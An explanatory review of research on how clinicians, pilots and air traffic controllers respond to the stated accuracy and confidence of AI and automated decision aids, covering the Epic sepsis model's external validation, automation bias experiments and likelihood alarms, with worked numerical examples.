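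Suppose an AI gives 300 flags a score of 80%. The radiologist is fairly sure that 200 of them are real, and 190 are. She doubts the other 100, and 50 of those are real. The score is calibrated, because 240 of the 300 flags are real. Now suppose that 60% of the flags scored at 60% are real, whether or not she doubts them. Among the flags she doubts, those scored at 80% are then less likely to be real (50%) than those scored at 60%. If she orders more tests only when a flag has at least a 55% chance of being real, she should order them for the doubtful flags scored at 60% but not for those scored at 80%, which she would have no reason to expect from the scores on the screen.

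Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence aligned with the person's if the chance of a nodule never falls as the person or the AI becomes more confident. Multicalibration can achieve this by treating the person's levels of confidence as groups. The radiologist would record her own confidence first. The screen would then show 95% for the flags she is fairly sure about and 50% for those she doubts, and both figures would be accurate, unlike Vodrahalli's scores.

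*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a later experiment by the same researchers, in which 703 people played a card game with an AI's help. They made better decisions when the AI's confidence was more closely aligned with their own, and multicalibration improved both alignment and decisions. A card game provides plenty of data on how confident people are and how often they are right, but most hospitals would have to start collecting such data to use multicalibration in this way.

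### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a wrong figure in everyday use involves a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released the tool in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's documentation gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which would mean a 76% to 83% chance that the tool scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't.

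*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) evaluated the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The gap came largely from what each side counted as a correct prediction. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict what doctors have already recognised. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis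 wasn't wrong, but the two sides disagreed about the definition. Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Studies at other hospitals found similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies covering 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65. AUCs at the sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two county emergency departments, the tool caught 14.7% of sepsis cases and its median warning time was zero minutes.

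Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Epic's figures for the second version held up much better. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems that had all adjusted the model. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a doctor who moved between these hospitals could not assume that a score of 30 meant the same thing.

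An AUC can be accurate without measuring what the clinician needs to know. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the unadjusted second version of the tool in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. But the tool produces a new score every 15 minutes, and clinicians have to respond to each alert as it appears. When Tuttle's team checked repeatedly during each stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and about 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

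The overall figure also did not show that the model performed worse for older patients. The patient-level AUC was 0.87 for people under 34 but 0.75 for those over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases.

### Does experience correct a false figure?

A person who kept count of the AI's results could discover that a figure was wrong, but only after many cases. She would need about 140 cases with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of telling an AI that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. She would need about that many in each confidence band to check a confidence score. The workers in the speed-dating experiment relied less on the stated accuracy after 20 cases, but the screen kept count for them.

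Nizri's participants saw the true outcome after each of their 20 cases. They gave clearly lower trust ratings to a model whose predictions were unrelated to the outcomes, but not to one whose scores were off by six to nine points. Apparently, people can quickly recognise a useless model but do not notice an ordinary calibration error.

An outdated figure is harder to notice because earlier successes keep the average high. If an AI is right on 90% of its first 900 cases and 70% of the next 100, its overall accuracy is still 88%. Experiments have tested more directly how physicians react when an AI's performance declines.

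These calculations assume that people learn the outcomes. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) makes the same assumption in proving that alignment can make it easier to learn when to trust an AI. For example, a radiologist with five levels of confidence and an AI with 20 possible scores may have to learn what to do in 100 combinations. Alignment reduces this to one cutoff score for each of her five levels. The proof requires her to find out the truth after every decision, including when she does nothing.

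Which outcomes people learn about often depends on their own decisions. Suppose the radiologist accepts 60 of her 140 flags, including 40 of the 45 that are real, and dismisses the other 80. The patients whose flags she accepted have more tests, and she hears that 40 of the 60 had a nodule. Based on these results, flags seem to be right 67% of the time, about double the true rate of 32%. She doesn't hear about the five real nodules she dismissed unless those patients come back.

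The AI's advice can also affect the outcomes used to check its accuracy. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. Sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed close to their historical levels after the new version was introduced, so the effect was probably small there. But a hospital that checked its figure this way every year could keep confirming a number that its own alerts had helped to produce. To avoid this, it could run the model for a while without showing staff the alerts, as Patel and colleagues recommend doing before deployment, or follow up a random sample of the patients whose alerts staff dismissed.

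## How do clinicians respond to displayed accuracy and confidence?

Clinicians tend to switch to an AI's diagnosis when it comes with a high probability, and the least experienced switch most readily. This helps them when the AI is right and misleads them when it is wrong. Clinical studies have rarely shown people the same advice with and without the probability, so it is much less clear how much of the effect comes from displaying it.

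*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies. Of these, 86 compared clinicians with and without AI help, which tests the AI's advice as a whole and not the figures beside it. Of the 53 studies that featured explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 found benefits such as better accuracy, and 22 found that some formats added mental effort or led to overreliance. Some studies found both benefits and problems.

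Several well-known experiments show only that clinicians follow wrong advice. An experiment must also vary the displayed performance figure to show how that figure affects clinicians' decisions.

### Changing what clinicians see

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) compared four displays in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. They recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Participants diagnosed each lesion on their own, then saw one of the displays and could change their answer.

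| Help | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| The AI's probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, chosen by the AI | No improvement |
| The share of earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | Improved |

The malignancy percentage probably failed because it doesn't distinguish between the three malignant diagnoses. An 84% chance of malignancy might still help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy.

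No display named the AI's preferred diagnosis without its probability, so the 13-point gain isn't evidence that showing probabilities works better than showing a recommendation alone. Participants could also have gained as much by copying the AI's preferred diagnosis every time, because its average accuracy across the seven diagnoses was 77.7% and each batch of images contained equal numbers of all seven.

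Participants seem to have used the numbers. They changed their diagnosis more often when the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than it gave theirs, and they seldom kept a diagnosis that the AI ranked below third. In a follow-up with 155 people, Tschandl's team rearranged some of the probabilities so that a wrong diagnosis had the highest one. A median gain of 9.5 percentage points became a loss of 6.3, and the loss affected experts as well as beginners. But rearranging the probabilities also changed which diagnosis the AI recommended, so the recommendation may have persuaded participants rather than the number.

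The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, compared with 14.7% for the experts. The experts gained about 13 points when they were unsure and nothing when they were confident. The team judged their confidence from how long they took to answer. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that confident experts should ignore the AI. That would save time, but the estimate for confident experts ranged from a loss of seven points to a gain of five, so it doesn't rule out some benefit.

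Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested a more common kind of confidence score in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take and often interpret X-rays, to look for injuries in arms and hands. Each participant judged up to three examinations, first alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The AI had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

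| Share of correct answers | Alone | After heatmap | After diagnosis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Because the question was yes or no, participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong is also the rate at which they caught its errors. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students caught about half of its errors and qualified radiographers caught about two thirds. Both groups had been more accurate on those cases before seeing the diagnosis.

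Participants working alone did better on the cases the AI got wrong than on those it got right, which should have made overrides unusually valuable. Berger and colleagues found the opposite in their ten datasets, where human and AI errors overlapped. The 21 examinations here are too few to show that this AI and radiographers generally make different mistakes.

The percentage could have been misleading. The AI was 99.3% confident in one of its wrong diagnoses and 65% confident in another. Rainey's team did not compare how participants responded to high and low confidence, and every AI diagnosis was shown with a percentage. Participants also always saw the heatmap first, so some of the later change could have come from looking at the images again.

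The 12 dermatologists in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* saw a confidence score for each image and also knew that the system's overall accuracy was 80%, so their results can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of knowing the accuracy.

### How radiologists weigh a probability

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how doctors use an AI's probabilities. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the AI's probability for each condition, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They gave their own probabilities and said whether the patient needed follow-up. The researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five specialists.

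The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI had no access to, did improve them, so the radiologists had some good reasons not to defer completely to the AI.

The average effect of the AI's help combined gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the help when the AI was highly confident and worse when it was uncertain. The help also improved the performance of those who were unsure of their own answer and worsened the performance of those who were confident.

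Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines the AI's output with her own opinion:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The odds are the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when the condition is present than when it is absent. For an ideal reasoner, b and d both equal 1, and she also adjusts the AI's evidence for anything she has already taken into account.

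The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion (b was smaller than d), an error Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This is the double-counting error that Kong and colleagues model.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a nodule, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's output is 16 times as likely if there is a nodule as if there isn't. If that evidence were entirely new to her, her odds should become 4 to 1, or 80%. If b is only 0.5, she multiplies her odds by 4 instead of 16 and reaches odds of 1 to 1, or 50%.

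Now suppose the AI is mostly responding to a shadow that she has already considered. Given what she has seen, its output is only twice as likely with a nodule as without one, so the right answer is 33%. Her 50% is too high even though she gave the AI half weight, and it is further from 33% than the 20% she started with.

Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that giving an AI too little weight would not, on its own, leave a radiologist worse off than having no AI. The harm comes from counting shared evidence twice. An impressive accuracy figure might therefore make things worse by raising b, the weight she gives the AI's evidence. In the example, giving that evidence full weight without adjusting for the shared shadow would bring her estimate to 80%.

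Before starting, these radiologists saw the AI's results on several conditions and a comparison of its performance with that of other radiologists. They also looked at 50 example patients and had to pass a comprehension test. Only 16% later said they thought the AI was inaccurate, so doubt about its accuracy is unlikely to be the main reason they gave it too little weight. But because all of them saw this information, the experiment can't show what they would have done without it.

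Doctors may also give too little weight to chatbots. In a trial that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors scored 76% on written diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4, an older language model, and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%.

### An override rate without clinicians

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello et al., 2025) reports a far larger effect from a scoring method, but no clinician saw the scores or overrode anything. A formula decided which diagnoses to count as overridden. With the scoring method, the share counted as overridden fell from 87.64% to 33.29%, and to 1.7% for diagnoses with 90–99% confidence. The paper presents these figures as evidence about clinicians' trust.

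Yu's team used a language model, Qwen 2.5, to produce diagnoses from 6,689 old records of heart patients at a Boston hospital. The model also rated its own confidence and how clearly it had explained its reasoning. For diagnoses with the highest rating for clarity, the formula was

score = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × length.

Similarity measured how closely the wording matched the diagnosis already in the patient's record. Length was 1 for answers of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 for others. A score below 0.55 counted as an override. Diagnoses with lower clarity ratings had different weights and higher thresholds.

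The fall from 87.64% to 33.29% came from adjusting the formula and refining the model. The 1.7% is no more informative about people, because confidence is part of the score, so the formula will accept most diagnoses with high confidence. (The 1.7% is 40 of 2,298 diagnoses. The paper prints 390, which doesn't fit its totals.) A doctor also couldn't use this formula for a new patient, since it needs the diagnosis she is trying to make.

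Nor do fewer overrides mean better diagnoses here. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the accepted diagnoses were right. A diagnosis with maximum confidence, the highest clarity rating and a similarity of only 0.1 would score at least

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.67

and pass easily. The formula can therefore accept a confident diagnosis that barely resembles the one in the record. Yu's team plan to compare its decisions with physicians' overrides, which would be the first test of whether it has anything to do with clinicians' trust.

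### When the advice is wrong

Experiments have found that many clinicians follow wrong advice, even on tasks they normally do well. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious mammograms looked, with an AI's suggested rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build up the AI's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

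Inexperienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were correct 82.3% and 45.5% of the time, respectively. Experience helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly.

The early run of correct suggestions gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI. A system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the later mammograms, has about a 3% chance of getting its first ten right. But the experiment didn't vary that early record or a displayed accuracy figure, so it can't show how much either contributed. The percentages also compare mammograms that came with correct suggestions to others that came with incorrect ones, rather than the same mammograms read with and without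 AI.

Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez also reviews a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed incorrect advice. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm preliminary because it comes from single studies or studies with weak designs.

A low confidence score ought to warn clinicians about some of these errors. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) examined whether it does. Eight pathologists examined 115 throat biopsies twice, once with an AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. The AI gave its diagnosis with a confidence percentage and a label of "high" or "low".

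The AI helped overall. In 312 readings of slides with invasive cancer, the pathologists missed the cancer 35 times with the AI, and the published detection rates imply about 54 misses without it. But in 19 of the 35 misses, the AI had missed the cancer too. Those 19 came from six slides, and the display had marked all six as low confidence.

In five of these readings, the pathologist had found the cancer without the AI. Two less experienced pathologists accepted diagnoses of mild abnormality or none at all, while two specialists diagnosed a severe precancerous change. The specialists were also wrong, but a patient with that diagnosis would be more likely to be treated.

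In most of their other misses, the pathologists downgraded to a precancerous change a slide that the AI had correctly labelled as cancer with high confidence. Using the score only to decide when to look more closely might have prevented some of the low-confidence errors, but not these.

Bellahsen-Harrar's team propose a pop-up warning for low-confidence predictions. The idea is worth testing, but it rests on a handful of readings. Every pathologist with AI help also saw the confidence score, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have missed more cancers without the score.

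### When doctors can see the outcomes

Clinicians might reject bad advice if they could see what happened to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, using an invented disease and drug. An AI had supposedly classified each of 60 patients as highly or only slightly sensitive to the drug. Doctors saw no accuracy figure for the AI, but after deciding whether to treat each patient, they immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

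The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whichever label they had. In the second, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Slightly sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
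|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The doctors' choices made the labels in the first experiment look more accurate than they were. The doctors treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. To see that the labels were wrong, a doctor had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

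That can't explain the second experiment, where the two groups recovered equally often. But doctors treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw most of them get better. With only about seven untreated patients for comparison, they could easily have credited the drug for recoveries that would have happened anyway.

In the first experiment, the doctors rated the classification's reliability at 3.65 out of five, and this rating didn't predict whom they treated. Someone who knows nothing about a disease may reasonably start by following the only information available. It is more worrying that the doctors still believed in the difference after seeing 60 outcomes. However, the experiment can't show whether they would have been just as reluctant to question labels from another doctor.

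### When a reliable system begins to fail

A stated accuracy can also make it harder to notice that an AI has stopped working. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants classify heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

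Participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, with 97% sensitivity and 89% specificity. They then classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The AI was right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the last block, the sound-wave pictures also came from different recordings than the sounds, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

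Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants would have been more accurate in the first block if they had never overridden the AI. In the last block the AI was wrong about every recording, so they could have got them all right by always overriding it, but they followed it 42% of the time. In the three later blocks they were more accurate than the failing AI but less accurate than participants working without it.

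Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Participants' trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

Schlicker's team expected that making people decide first would help. Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their minds. Overall, they were no more accurate than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last block they got 52% right, compared with 65% for the other group. Each group had only 24 people, so it is too early to conclude that deciding first does harm.

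The accuracy of these participants' first answers stayed about the same throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell. It began to fall before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the stated 96% may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time on her own, believes the 96% figure and assumes that her errors are independent of the AI's. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is right are

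(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.04 × 0.75) = 8 to 1.

Even though she decided first, she should therefore switch to the AI's answer and count the disagreement as further evidence that she isn't very good at this.

The clinician could still notice a problem by counting how often she disagrees with the AI. She would disagree with a 90% accurate AI on about three recordings in ten, and with one that is always wrong on seven or eight. But she would have to suspect the AI already, and she never learns which diagnoses were correct.

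The experiment can't confirm that the 96% figure caused the problem, because every participant read it. A comparison group with no figure, or with a warning that accuracy could change, would have tested the idea. The decline in accuracy was also much steeper than most hospitals are likely to see. A slower one should be harder to detect, although doctors at the bedside would have more information about each patient.

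### Overrides in everyday practice

Experiments last an hour or two, but clinicians may use the same system for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year.

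The radiologists may have learned that the AI's flags were usually right. They may also have had less time to question the flags, since each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled. Patient deaths did not change, which is some evidence against a serious decline in care, but mortality is a crude measure of whether radiologists read individual scans correctly.

A 12% override rate could be sensible in one clinic and dangerously low in another, depending on how many of the AI's flags are false. Agreement rates don't measure this. Klontzas and colleagues describe a clot detector for which 63% of flags were false where 3% of patients had a clot. If 20% of patients had a clot, only about 18% of its flags would be false.

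Individual radiologists also varied, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive findings and others almost none. If they were seeing similar patients, some must have relied on the AI too much or too little.

Doctors routinely dismiss prescribing software's warnings about drug interactions, allergies and high doses. Many of these warnings are correct but don't call for any change to the prescription. For example, two drugs may interact, but the doctor already knows this and has lowered the dose. The software could be nearly always right about interactions and still have a very low positive predictive value for prescriptions that need changing.

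If 5% of warnings call for a change, a doctor has a 36% chance that none of her next 20 will. After 200 warnings, she will have correctly dismissed about 190, and dismissing the next one without reading it will seem reasonable. Doctors could learn the same habit from a sepsis alert that is right 12% of the time, as the original Epic model's was at Michigan. Strong and colleagues found that frequent false alarms also gave clinicians more to review and disrupted their work.

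A 95% override rate would be right for these warnings if doctors overrode only the needless ones. The danger is that doctors stop distinguishing the needless warnings from the few that matter. As with the factory alarms, if missing a problem is 20 times as bad as making a needless change, even a doctor who knows only that 5% of the warnings matter should act on the warning. But she can usually do better by reading it and checking the patient's record.

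A hospital could lower its override rate by making warnings harder to dismiss, but this wouldn't make them more useful. Removing needless warnings would work better. If the hospital could identify and remove 75 of the 95 needless warnings in every 100, doctors would see only 25, and one in five of those would call for a change.

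## How do pilots and air traffic controllers respond to reliability information?

A pilot whose aircraft is losing lift may have only seconds to respond to a warning and no other way to find out what is wrong, whereas a doctor can usually check the patient's record first. In the best-known experiment on this problem, pilots coped better when they could see a decision aid's confidence level at each moment than when they knew only its overall reliability. Air traffic controllers can check most alerts against their own radar screens, and they seem to cope well even when many alerts are false.

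### Wrong advice about ice

Ice on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, can cause a stall, in which the iced surface suddenly loses lift. The two kinds of stall need nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other makes the problem worse. The pilot should lower the nose and add power after a wing stall, but pull back on the controls and retract the flaps after a tailplane stall.

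In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe a project to build an aid that would use a neural network to work out how ice was affecting an aircraft. In their survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% said they detected ice mainly by sight. But pilots can't always see the tailplane, so they would often have little evidence of their own to check the aid's diagnosis against.

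Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 commercial pilots each fly 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Eight approaches involved wing ice, eight involved tailplane ice and four had no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do. The displays were right 70% of the time. Bragg and colleagues give stall rates as an example of the results.

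| Information from the aid | Stalls |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

Pilots who got wrong information from either a status or a command display did worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was greatest with commands and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. With a status display, unlike a command, the pilot has to choose the response herself, which gives her another chance to notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit.

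Bragg and colleagues suggest using commands when a pilot must act at once, and status displays when there is more time or a wrong action would have very serious consequences. These criteria conflict for icing, because a stall is urgent and the wrong recovery can be fatal.

The stall rates allow a rough estimate of how reliable the aid would have to be to help. If it is right in a share r of approaches, the expected stall rate is

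18.1% × r + 88.9% × (1 − r).

At 70% reliability, this comes to 39%, which is worse than the 30% without an aid. The aid would have to be about 83% reliable to match performance without it. This assumes that the rates are typical of all the approaches and that pilots would treat a more reliable aid the same way, though they would probably follow it more readily, including when it was wrong.

### Showing how confidence changes

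McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether better information about reliability could prevent some of these errors. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network aid for icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continuously updated display of its confidence.

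The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and their estimates of the aid's accuracy were closer to the truth.

The display showed the current level and recent trend of the aid's confidence in its diagnosis, so a pilot could see whether confidence was falling. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time when its confidence is high and 50% of the time when it is low, and that high and low confidence are equally common. Its overall reliability is 70%. Suppose also that when a pilot follows its diagnosis, the aircraft fails to recover in 20% of cases where the diagnosis is correct and 90% of cases where it is wrong.

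| What the pilot knows | Chance the diagnosis is wrong before she acts | Chance it is wrong after her response fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability of 70% | 30% | 66% |
| High confidence | 10% | 33% |
| Low confidence | 50% | 82% |

An operator who sees only the overall figure should reverse her response every time it fails. With the confidence display, she should reverse a failed response when confidence is low and persist with it when confidence is high.

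The icing study had a better result than most tests of confidence scores with general users. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment, found that confidence information did not make people's use of automation more accurate. The icing task may have suited such a display especially well. People guessing incomes or answering exam questions often had no better answer when they doubted the AI's, whereas a pilot who doubted a diagnosis of wing ice had an obvious alternative and got immediate feedback from the aircraft's behaviour.

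McGuirl and Sarter's experiment does not show whether the overall reliability figure had any effect, because no group used the aid without reliability information. The moving display may have helped partly by reminding pilots that the aid could be wrong.

### Alarms that show how likely a danger is

Likelihood alarms give the same information more simply, in grades such as "warning" and "caution". Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested them in 1988 on people who tracked a moving target while monitoring a set of numbers. The alarms used colours or synthetic speech to show how likely a problem was. They could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

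Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared likelihood alarms with ordinary two-state alarms, both when people could check the underlying data and when they couldn't. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, a later paper by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, describes three-level alarms as a promising way to guide people's responses and make their decisions more accurate.

Experiments with cockpit traffic alerts have been less encouraging. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that student pilots complied less with alerts when more of them were false, and that three levels of alert worked no better than two. Colcombe's dissertation on these displays describes four experiments. Aids with more false alarms made people worse at tracking and memory tasks they were doing at the same time, and likelihood alerts did not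 prevent this.

The benefit of grading alarms by how likely they are to be real may depend on whether people can safely ignore the lower grade. Suppose an aid raises 100 alarms, of which 20 are real. It labels 25 of them "warning", of which 15 are real, and 75 "caution", of which five are real. The pilot can now respond to warnings first, knowing that 60% are real. But if a missed danger could be fatal, she still has to check the cautions, and the aid still interrupts her 100 times.

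Checking can also be too burdensome to be worth the extra information. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found no advantage for likelihood alarms over ordinary ones when checking was more burdensome (*Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*).

### Responding to alarms in proportion to their reliability

When people can't check whether an alarm is real, many respond about as often as alarms are real. If 25% are real, they act on about 25%. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described this pattern in 1995 as probability matching. People would do better to respond to all the alarms or to none, as with any advice they can't judge.

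The table shows what happens with 100 alarms, of which 25 are real. Harm is measured in needless responses.

| Policy | Needless responses | Missed dangers | Harm if both cost the same | Harm if a miss costs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to all | 75 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Respond to 25 at random | 19 | 19 | 38 | 206 |
| Respond to none | 0 | 25 | 25 | 250 |

Matching is never the best policy here. It may still feel reasonable, because someone who responds to every alarm knows that three quarters of the responses will be unnecessary. Some people may also be looking for a pattern that would let them pick out the real alarms.

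A response rate of 25% doesn't prove this mistake, though. A pilot who looks out of the window before acting on a quarter of her alarms may be choosing the right ones. The 25% could also be an average across a group in which some people always respond and most never do.

In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled earlier experiments and found that people acted on more alarms without checking as the alarms' positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) rose. The regression coefficient was 0.74, so if both rates were in percentage points, a ten-point rise in predictive value went with about seven more unchecked responses per 100 alarms. People also checked less often as the automation improved.

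Schuler then ran experiments in which people looked for threats in images while doing a tracking task. Their responses gradually moved towards the calculated best policy as they learned whether each alarm had been real. Those given information about the alarms' reliability adjusted slightly faster. This suggests that a reliability figure can save people some learning time, but they can learn much of the same thing from feedback.

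### When an aid is worse than no aid

Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies in 2007 and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one when it is right less than about 70% of the time. Wickens and Colcombe, who put the threshold at around 75%, note that people may continue to depend on an aid less reliable than that, even when they would do better to ignore it. Ignoring an aid is especially hard for someone who is busy with another task and needs the help.

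A single threshold can't apply to every system. The stall rates in the icing experiment imply a threshold of about 83%, perhaps because pilots found the aid's errors hard to detect and harmful to follow.

A risk estimate with considerable uncertainty can still help people who have difficulty judging the risk themselves. Parmar (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, tested a display of the probability that a route would pass within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. People judged routes better with this probability than with a weather radar image alone, even when the probability was no more accurate than current forecasting allows. Their judgments improved further as the estimates became more accurate. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a journal paper on a similar display,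 recommends testing it with professional pilots in realistic flight simulators.

### False alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when a computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of these alerts were unnecessary in US centres that handle aircraft between airports, and 44% in facilities that handle aircraft near airports. The estimates rely partly on whether controllers responded, so they may count some alerts as unnecessary that controllers should have acted on.

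Researchers have worried that frequent false alerts would produce a "cry wolf" effect, in which controllers ignore true alerts or respond to them late. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect in radar records of 495 actual alerts. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across facilities.

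Controllers left more alerts unanswered in facilities with more false ones. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they were ignoring real alerts or responding more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

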